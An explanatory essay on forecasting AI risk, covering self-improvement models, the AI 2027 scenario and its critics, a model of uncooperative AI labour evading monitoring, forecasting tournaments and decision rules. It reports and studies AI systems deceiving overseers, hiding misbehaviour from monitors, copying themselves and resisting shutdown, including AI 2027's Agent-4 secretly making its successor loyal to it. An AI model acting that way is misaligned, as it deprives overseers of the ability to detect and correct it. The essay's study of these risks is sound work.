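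The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Early language models barely helped researchers, so the most recent points have probably added more than the average. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two members of the team called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why an acceleration might stop

An acceleration might not last even if it begins. Suppose training an AI system has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one. If they cut the computing power for that step to almost zero, the total falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI systems to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making existing software run faster.

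Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. One study found that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm does nothing until developers have enough computing power to exploit it. Automated research would then produce many good ideas but little increase in capability.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might rapidly become better at software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. A forecaster could then overestimate the effects on the rest of the economy by tracking only coding tests, or miss an acceleration inside AI companies by tracking only the economy.

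### AI 2027 and its critics

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures team. In the scenario, AI agents take over AI research, and one of them, Agent-4, secretly tries to make its successor loyal to it. The team supported the story with several quantitative forecasts, including a model of when AI systems would become good enough at programming to begin taking over AI research.

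One version of the timelines model extends the trend in AI systems' time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the systems can complete about half the time. Another version estimates when AI systems will master a set of research tests, then adds time for the remaining gaps between those tests and real work.

The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, with each doubling taking about the same time. The model gave considerable weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling is shorter than the last. To see how much this choice matters, suppose the first doubling takes five months and we want to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

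| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 66 months | 38 months |

On the superexponential curve, a starting horizon one-sixtieth as long delays the forecast date by only 11 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whatever its starting length. The assumed shape of the curve therefore determines much of the forecast, as it does when r is above 1.

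This curve was one of the main targets of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. Titotal argued that the model had neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good fit to past data. Another critic objected that the model left out uncertainty in some of the parameters that most affected its results.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors before publication. He had released an updated model in June 2025, which titotal said dealt with some of the objections, though most still applied. The forecasters replied that theirs was still the "least bad" timelines model available, and that publishing it let others examine their reasoning and improve on it.

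Some readers accepted most of the criticism but still saw a use for the model. *The practical value of flawed models* describes running the model's published code with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement about how closely a model has to match past data, and suggests that titotal sometimes demanded too much.

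titotal seems right that people shouldn't base major decisions on a curve with so little support. A model can be the least bad one available and still be unreliable. But rejecting the superexponential curve doesn't establish that growth will stay exponential, since that would also be an extrapolation. A sensible forecast would include both curves and show how far the date moves between them.

The AI Futures team later built another model of how AI capabilities might take off, the AI Futures model. Like the r model, it is mainly about how fast AI systems will improve, and it does not settle whether people could rely on the systems doing the research.

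### Will the AI that builds AI stay cooperative?

In a model of this second question, published by the AI research organisation EleutherAI in 2026, David Johnston divided the AI labour that goes into building new AI systems into two shares. Cooperative work supports human oversight, while uncooperative work makes future systems harder to oversee or correct. Each kind of work tends to produce systems that do the same kind. The division is by task, so a system that undermines oversight in 5% of its tasks contributes to both shares.

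Let u be the uncooperative share. The main equation is:

du/dσ = γ × (Fᵤ/F − u)

Here σ increases by 1 each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. Fᵤ/F is the uncooperative fraction of newly produced AI labour, and γ measures how quickly new systems replace old ones. The uncooperative share rises whenever new AI labour is less cooperative than existing labour. Because σ measures growth instead of time, the share follows the same path whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

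New uncooperative work has two sources, and developers block part of it:

Fᵤ = (1 − fixed fraction) × (leakage + k × u)

Leakage is the uncooperative work that people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident, for example through a training method that rewards cheating. The self-propagation rate, k, is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, so a k of 1 means neither has an advantage. The fixed fraction is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and corrected.

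Developers cannot measure u directly. They see only the observed fraction of it:

observed misbehaviour = observed fraction × u

The observed fraction rises as people and cooperative AI systems improve their monitoring. It falls as AI systems become more complex and as uncooperative work makes misbehaviour harder to detect. Johnston combined everything that hides misbehaviour into one quantity.

### From 5% to 25%

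Johnston set the starting value for observed misbehaviour at 2.5%, based mainly on OpenAI's monitoring of its models and on Google DeepMind's tests of AI agents. He guessed that monitoring catches about half of all misbehaviour, which puts the true share at 5%. He then chose a leakage rate of 6.2%, which keeps the share roughly steady under present conditions, and set k to 1.

With these values, the uncooperative share of AI labour rises as AI systems take over work from people. At the start, human labour is five times AI labour, and about 5% of new AI labour is uncooperative. Leakage contributes about 4.5 percentage points of this and self-propagation 0.6. If people did almost none of the work and the uncooperative share were still 5%, self-propagation would contribute 3.8 points, and about 8% of new AI labour would be uncooperative.

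The share eventually levels off at about 25%. It passes 10%, which Johnston somewhat arbitrarily treats as the threshold for high risk, about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour. It doesn't pass 20% until several years later. These dates assume that AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

The plateau is sensitive to small increases in self-propagation. With k at 1.03 instead of 1, the equations give a plateau of about 35%. At 1.04 there is no plateau below 100%, so uncooperative work eventually takes over completely. Tipping therefore begins at a rise of between 3% and 4% in self-propagation, through the same kind of fold as in the simple equation for tipping points.

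This result is less alarming than it sounds, because just past the fold the share rises so slowly that AI labour would have to double well over a hundred times before the takeover was complete. That would multiply AI labour by more than 10^30, and the model would have stopped making sense long before then. But nobody can measure k to within 4%, or even knows that it is constant, so we cannot tell from the equations whether the plateau exists.

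Larger changes matter sooner. Johnston ran the model many times with values of k between 0.85 and 1.35 and wide ranges for the other main parameters. In 35% of these runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% over the long term. Among the runs that ended above 20%, a quarter passed that level within about five months of AI labour overtaking human labour.

### Good and bad paths that look alike

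Observed misbehaviour gives some warning in the model. If it is at or below today's level when AI labour equals human labour, the probability of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%, and if it is higher, the probability falls to 29%. Misbehaviour this low is about 2.8 times as likely before a good outcome as before a bad one. The ratio rises to about 7 when AI labour is five times human labour, but by then there may be less time to respond.

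However, a low rate of observed misbehaviour can never establish whether a path is good or bad. For every good path in Johnston's sample, there was a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. Many bad paths, though, could be told apart from every good one.

In Johnston's example, today's reading of 2.5% could mean that about 5% of AI work is uncooperative and monitors catch half of it, or that nearly 40% is uncooperative and monitors catch about 7%. He considers such poor monitoring implausible and sets a lower limit of 30% on the fraction they catch. That limit is weak evidence about AI development because it comes from experiments with artificial monitoring tasks and from how often companies detect intrusions into their own computers.

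A sudden change would be easier to notice. Johnston modelled Agent-4 from *AI 2027* as a jump in leakage to 90%. Observed misbehaviour rose sharply before it fell, because new uncooperative systems need time to get better at hiding it. When he instead reached a similar end point with a constant high rate of leakage, there was no clear warning.

### Reasons for giving the model little weight

Johnston presents the model as a proof of concept for an early warning system and says it should not be used to pick out a likely future. Most of its important parameters come from weak proxies or general arguments. For example, he assumes that each unit of uncooperative work is twice as effective at avoiding detection as each unit of cooperative work is at improving detection, but says he has no strong reason to choose a factor of 2 over 10.

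The largest simplification is probably the assumption that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, since most misbehaviour today does not. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. Johnston makes the assumption because he expects self-propagating misbehaviour to become more common, and he calls it a crude way to include that trend.

He also holds leakage and self-propagation constant. When he let them vary over time, the proportion of good outcomes fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, because a temporary rise can do lasting damage. The model is least reliable when the uncooperative share is high, because it leaves out the possibility that developers would respond by spending more on safety, or that uncooperative systems would actively fight the others. The 25% plateau lies in this range, so the model gives stronger support to the claim that the share might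 pass 10% than to a claim about where it would stop.

The two models of AI progress also differ in their assumptions about the present. Johnston assumed that AI makes human developers about 20% faster, while Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold gain as a generous upper figure. On Johnston's scale, a fourfold gain would mean that AI labour is already three times human labour and that the period when self-propagation starts to matter has begun.

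Johnston found support for one of his predictions, that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI model. Anthropic has scored some models with successive versions of an automated audit, and their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to get worse even though the models had not changed.

This is only weak support for the theory. Almost anyone who thinks auditing is improving would have predicted the same result, whether or not uncooperative work reproduces itself. Anthropic also changed the AI model that judged the results each time, and a stricter judge could raise the scores without any new findings. A better test would be Johnston's prediction that observed misbehaviour will curve upwards as AI systems take over more of the work, if developers make no extra effort to prevent it. Over the same period, he expects researchers to find misbehaviour passing from one AI system to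 another.

### What to measure

Repeated audits could still be very informative if developers continued them long enough. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of an AI model's tasks, and later audits of the same model find 3%, 4%, 5% and 5% (invented figures). If the results have really levelled off, the true rate was about 5%, and the first audit caught about 40% of the misbehaviour. Repeating this for older and newer models would show whether monitoring is keeping up.

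To make this possible, developers would have to preserve old models, old audits and a representative sample of the work the models did. This is difficult because AI agents often search the web, and nobody can easily recreate the web as it was. The results would also arrive late. Johnston suggests that companies could partly make up for the delay by using older, better-understood systems for AI development instead of the newest ones.

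Johnston would also give high priority to measuring self-propagation directly. Researchers have already shown some of the ways one AI model can pass traits to another through training data. Turning such results into a value for k is difficult, because k depends on real working conditions and on the most effective route that uncooperative systems find. He thinks estimating k would take a whole research programme, including simulations and investigations of real failures.

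AI companies hold the most useful data for the models of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They also propose randomised trials to measure how much a more capable AI model adds to researchers' output. The results could replace the current estimate of 9% per point, which is based on a survey of one company's engineers.

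## Can early indicators settle disagreements between forecasters?

Early indicators will probably settle only a small part of the disagreement about AI risk by 2030. In one of the most thorough searches for good indicators, researchers estimated that a leading candidate would close about 5% of the gap between forecasters who were worried about AI and those who were not. The two groups were also uncertain about different things, so an answer that would change one group's forecasts would often have little effect on the other's.

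### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

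Participants made forecasts, explained them, discussed them in teams and then revised them. They could earn money by persuading others as well as by forecasting well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median estimates for AI:

| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
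| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. But the AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability at 12% or higher, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or lower.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

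People fairly often keep their views after working closely with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes scholars who had run joint studies with people they disagreed with. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

Arguments alone had not settled the disagreements, so evidence was the obvious next thing to try. *Improving judgments of existential risk* points out that short-range forecasts help with distant catastrophes only if they concern real precursors. It recommends rewarding forecasters for finding early-warning indicators, which ordinary tournaments do not do.

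### Looking for indicators together

FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration. In this method, people who disagree try to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. FRI recruited 11 "skeptics", who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

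During the project, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Part of this small convergence came from events outside the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to react.

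The gap in this smaller group seems unlikely to come from skeptics not understanding the case for danger, although some readers of the tournament results had suspected this of the superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a survey at the end, each group's summary of the other's main arguments was much like the other group's own summary.

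The skeptics and the concerned group also agreed on more than a reader would expect from the headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years.

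The concerned and skeptical forecasters expected events to unfold at very different speeds. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. It is hard to see what measurement by 2030 could show which starting point is better.

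### How much is an answer worth?

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for indicators, and turned the most promising into questions, almost all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what they would then think of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the estimate after a "no" from the rule that a person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates:

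risk now = P(yes) × risk after yes + P(no) × risk after no

In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. If AI does not show this by 2030, her estimate must fall to 15.7%.

The value of information is how much an answer would reduce her uncertainty on average. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is:

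uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's uncertainty is now 0.2173. It would rise to 0.2575 after a "yes", because 28% is closer to 50%, and fall to 0.1887 after a "no". The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.2128. The question is therefore worth 0.0045, or about 2% of what Alice would gain from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen.

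That was about as good as the concerned group's top questions, though it may sound small. Many participants had very low estimates, and Rosenberg and colleagues thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%, so they chose a logarithmic measure.

A question can be informative without bringing people closer together, so the researchers also calculated a "value of discrimination", which compares how much two people disagree now with how much they expect to disagree after learning the answer. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI enormously accelerated economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They differ only because Alice gives the acceleration a 1% chance and Bob gives it a 44% chance, so learning the answer would end almost all of their disagreement. None of the real questions was expected to reduce disagreement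 nearly this much.

### The strongest indicators

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between skeptics and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap within a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

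The following table gives median answers to this question and some others. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not show any one person's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Skeptics: chance of a yes | Skeptics: risk after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
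| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

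If METR reported a positive finding, the typical skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold but would still be 25 times lower than the typical concerned forecaster's. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face does not by itself answer the question of what METR would find, because that question is about a particular set of abilities. The attack was, however, a real-world case of harmful behaviour, and skeptics had said such cases would persuade them more than theory.

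The most informative questions for each group included whether people they trusted would change their minds. Such questions help predict what someone will believe in 2030, but they are a poor way to learn about AI. If superforecasters become more worried, they will presumably have seen something alarming, and that would be the real indicator. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this explanation more likely than people following their peers, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

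Several popular indicators had no value for the typical member of either group. These included faster near-term economic growth, laws requiring tests before companies release AI models, and AI systems writing academic articles and successful apps. People who cite such events in arguments about AI risk may be focusing on something that neither side thinks matters much to the outcome.

Arithmetic also helps explain why the skeptics expected to learn little. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability. Someone at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 0.6% chance of ever rising to 20% without being inconsistent, while someone at 20% can give up to an 80% chance of ending up near zero. So low expected updates don't show that the skeptics are closed-minded. A better test is whether they would change their estimates after an event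 they consider improbable, and on the METR question they said they would.

The 5% figure is uncertain. Participants spent only about 10 minutes on most questions and about an hour on a few, including METR's. Several surprising answers at once might close much more of the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what people would think in that case. The two sides may also have pictured different events. When asked about an AI system that resists shutdown, a worried person may imagine one that defies governments, while a skeptic may imagine a technicality in a laboratory. The best questions may not have been among the 250 ideas.

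### What became known later

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
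| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are weaker evidence for the experts' view of AI risk than the product of their ratios suggests. Multiplying the ratios makes the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but this assumes that the results were independent. They were not, because faster progress in language models than people had expected would raise all four. Multiplying the ratios therefore counts much the same surprise four times. The Olympiad result alone has a ratio of about 3.7.

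Even a ratio of 65 would mainly be evidence about who understood the pace of progress. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100, but disagreed about what would happen once it existed.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups forecast too much progress in climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

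The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. This comparison used accuracy on all topics, so it doesn't show whether people who were right about AI in particular gave higher or lower estimates. As a group, the experts were more accurate about AI progress and more worried about AI, but two groups are far too few to establish a pattern.

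The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* reports an early result similar to the tournament's. Experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast those effects will come. In February 2026, FRI published a survey wave that asked superforecasters when AI would beat their own forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full results were very different from FRI's summary. Good Judgment promotes superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer. Because the panel surveys people repeatedly, it should eventually show whether their forecasts move closer together as evidence comes in.

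### Do these probabilities have any basis?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any estimate of this risk. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a trusted theory, or a record of good judgment.

Induction needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question. Car insurers have one. As reference classes for AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

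Deduction needs a model that people have good reason to trust. For example, such a model exists for the extinction risk from asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics can be used to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Multiplying frequency by consequence works here because the whole system is physical. The outcome for AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some forecasters use the amount of computation in a human brain to estimate when AI will match people, but even a correct date would not settle whether people lose control.

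Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that the top quarter of AI experts in the tournament gave estimates at least 100 times as high as the bottom quarter of superforecasters. In the participants' explanations, they found speculation that anyone might offer, and no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

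The case against treating any one of these figures as a measurement is strong. The models of AI development described earlier do not weaken it much, because their outcomes depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. Observers have more evidence than they did in 2024, because AI agents have attacked real organisations, but such incidents are still far from providing a reference class for extinction.

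### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A good record might still show whose judgment to trust. Two common ways to score a forecast of probability p are:

Brier score = (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

logarithmic score = the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened

A lower Brier score is better, and so is a logarithmic score closer to zero. Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The table compares two forecasts of a rare event.

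| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | −13.8 |

As long as an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores almost as well as one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers for years and still have an excellent record.

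Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who judge events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1%. This affects only about one event in 100, and the expected penalty is small even for those. Averaged over all events, it is about a ten-thousandth of a point for the logarithmic score and a millionth of a point for the Brier score. Luck causes far larger differences in scores. They calculate that being 95% sure F would come out ahead would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

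These numbers are so large partly because F and G judge different sets of events, and one set may be easier to predict. If they judged the same events, their scores would differ only where G had raised a forecast to 1%. With the other assumptions unchanged, roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough with either score. G would have raised about 1,000 of them and would expect ten of those events to happen, but only about five would.

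A test of only rare events would be quicker still. If G gave a 1% probability to each of 300 separate one-in-a-million events and none happened, the rule of three would already suggest that 1% was too high. So calling the habit "simply empirically undetectable" is an overstatement. But the test would need hundreds of comparable rare events, and showing that a probability is as low as one in a million would take millions of them. The missing reference class is the more serious objection, because people who did well on the test might be no better than anyone else at judging AI.

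Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range. This seems only partly right. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million will score best on average by saying about 0.5%, which is half the top of the range and the probability they should give to the event. This estimate looks inflated only when compared with the median of the range.

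They name other possible causes of exaggeration, including that people who already worry about AI may be more likely to join the forecasting community. They examine reasons for underestimates in less detail because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be a reasonable principle for making laws, but it cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

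### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The hope is that if everyone tries hard to find the truth, the best way to predict what others will say is to find it too. On questions where researchers could compare the two methods, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

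Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this depends on two assumptions that may fail for AI risk. The first is that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which is doubtful if there is little evidence to find. The second is that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say, but anyone can start from the tournament medians that FRI published. A participant who believes the risk is 10% but expects the others to settle near 0.4% would do better to answer 0.4% if paid for matching them. Later forecasts could then cluster around the old medians without anyone having learned anything, and a reader might mistake the clustering for growing agreement.

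Predictions of opinion are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on the expert panel after critics found an error involving a question about what others would answer. If forecasters predict that 30% of a panel will choose a scenario, that doesn't mean they think the scenario has a 30% chance of happening.

### Can policymakers do without the numbers?

Defenders of these forecasts reply that everyone who discusses AI policy is already making forecasts, and that numbers make them easier to compare, since people understand phrases such as "very unlikely" in widely different ways. Numbers also let others see how someone's view changes after an event, and who was repeatedly surprised. So far, the tournament's results only weakly support using numbers this way, because forecasters' short-range accuracy had no clear connection with their estimates of long-term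 risk.

The reply is more convincing when applied to Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations. They say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is itself a forecast without a reference class or a tested model. They also want policies that suit a range of possible risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. To choose such policies, a government needs some idea of how wide the range is. One reader commented under their essay that, given the uncertainty, a policy should also help if the risk is high.

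Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of nearer AI milestones, such as effects on jobs or military spending on AI, can be useful, because forecasters can build a record on them and the stakes of a mistake are lower. But they object that a single probability of extinction appears more precise than the reasoning behind it. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends other mathematical tools for situations where ignorance matters more than chance.

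An accurate estimate of extinction risk can still mislead, because it usually includes a guess about how people will respond. Another reader of the essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for the Earth. If people were certain to deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. One can calculate the risk from an asteroid with no mission, but it is much harder to say what AI development would look like without any safety work, since companies need their products to do what customers want. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023, three did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. If governments had done less because of the lower estimates, they would have removed some of the reasons for lowering them.

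## When should one act on a model instead of waiting for observations?

Acting on a model makes sense when the expected loss is much larger than the downside of acting and a warning would probably come too late. People can often judge both conditions without a precise probability, which helps when probabilities are very uncertain, as they are for advanced AI.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a model gives a 5% probability of a loss of 1,000, and we can remove the danger now at a cost of 20 (all numbers are invented). Doing nothing would lose 50 on average, so acting now is better than never acting. The same is true for any probability above 2% (20/1,000).

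We could also wait for a warning. If the danger is real, a warning comes in time with probability d, and the same action then works just as well. Otherwise we lose 1,000. The average cost of waiting is:

0.05 × [20d + 1,000(1 − d)] = 50 − 49d

The average cost of waiting is less than 20 only if d is above about 61%. If false alarms also occur in 20% of the cases where the danger is not real, and we act on every alarm, waiting costs another 3.8 on average, so d has to be above about 69%.

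If there are no false alarms, 61% is also the value of d above which someone who has waited and seen no warning no longer has reason to act. When d is 61%, seeing no warning lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 2%, where acting is only just worthwhile. When d is 20%, it lowers the probability only to about 4%, so someone who has waited and seen no warning should still act if they can.

People often don't know when their last chance to act will be. NASA could have called off the Challenger launch at any time before the boosters ignited, so waiting a few more hours for information would have had little downside, but nobody can identify such a moment for AI.

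The value of d can matter as much as the risk. If the risk is 3%, waiting is better when d is above 34%, and if the risk is 10%, waiting is better when d is above 82%. Two forecasters who put the risk at 3% and 10% should therefore both act now if they think d is 20%. Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics at Mechanize is about d, since the critics expect problems to show up while people can still correct them.

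The answer also depends on the action:

| Change to the example | Average cost of acting now | Waiting is better if d is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 61% |
| The action costs 40 | 40 | 21% |
| The action removes only half the risk, early or late | 45 | 21% |
| The action removes all the risk now, but only half after a warning | 20 | Waiting is never better |
| We can recover 15 of the 20 if there was no danger | 5.75 | 90% |
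| The action permanently destroys a benefit of 30 if there was no danger | 48.5 | 3% |

Acting late is often less effective than acting early, as it would have been for the ozone layer. In the example, if the action is half as effective after a warning, the loss from waiting is 26 even if the warning always comes.

The case for waiting is stronger when an action is irreversible, as the last row shows. An untested model can therefore justify a temporary pause much more easily than a permanent ban.

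### Combining models with observations

The 5% in the example came from one model, but forecasters often have several that disagree. They can weight each model by the probability that it is roughly right, and keep some weight for the possibility that all are wrong. The combined risk is the weighted average.

Suppose the risk is 20% under model A and 1% under model B, and the forecaster uses 5% if both models are wrong. The forecaster then observes something that was more probable under A than under B.

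| Possibility | Risk | Weight before | Probability of the observation | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A is roughly right | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B is roughly right | 1% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Both are wrong | 5% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The combined risk rises from 9.4% to 13.2%. (This assumes that the observation changes only the weights, not the risk within each model.)

Keeping some weight on "both are wrong" matters most when an observation is unlikely under both models. Suppose an observation had a probability of 1% under A and 1% under B, and the forecaster gave it 20% if both were wrong. Seeing it would raise the weight on "both are wrong" from 20% to 83%. A forecaster who had left out this possibility would still give A and B equal weights and keep trusting them, even though both had failed. Atmospheric chemists faced this kind of surprise in 1985, when the Antarctic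 ozone measurements did not fit any standard model.

The numbers in the last row of the table are the hardest to defend, because "both are wrong" makes no specific prediction. A forecaster can still check how much they matter. If the fallback were 0% instead of 5%, the combined risk after the observation would be 12.2%, and if it were 20%, 16.2%. Any of these figures would justify paying 20 to prevent a loss of 1,000.

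Models that share an assumption should not count as independent support for each other. Models may also measure something other than risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scores for what an AI system can do are inputs to a risk estimate, which also requires working out how that ability could lead to harm, and how likely and severe the harm would be. They recommend updating these estimates with new test results and incidents.

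An alarming model can affect the decision even if its weight is small. In the original example, if model B had all the remaining weight, model A would need a weight of only about 5% to justify acting. The arithmetic is correct, but it also lets anyone demand action by inventing a frightening enough model. Forecasters should ask what such a model has predicted correctly and also include models in which the action itself does harm.

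### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Some people would rather not use probabilities at all when they are this uncertain. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends maximin, the precautionary rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of 20 if we act now and 1,000 if we wait, so maximin favours acting now.

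Maximin would give the same answer even if the probability of the loss were one in a billion. Tokson, a law professor, avoids this by applying the rule only to "nontrivial" risks of catastrophe. But deciding whether a risk is nontrivial requires at least a rough estimate of its probability.

Tokson thinks people can estimate the probability of an AI disaster from precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, some AI systems have pursued goals that their developers did not intend, and humans have driven many other species to extinction. One could estimate the probability of each step towards disaster, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Tokson was answering, reject such precedents as too unlike the case in question.

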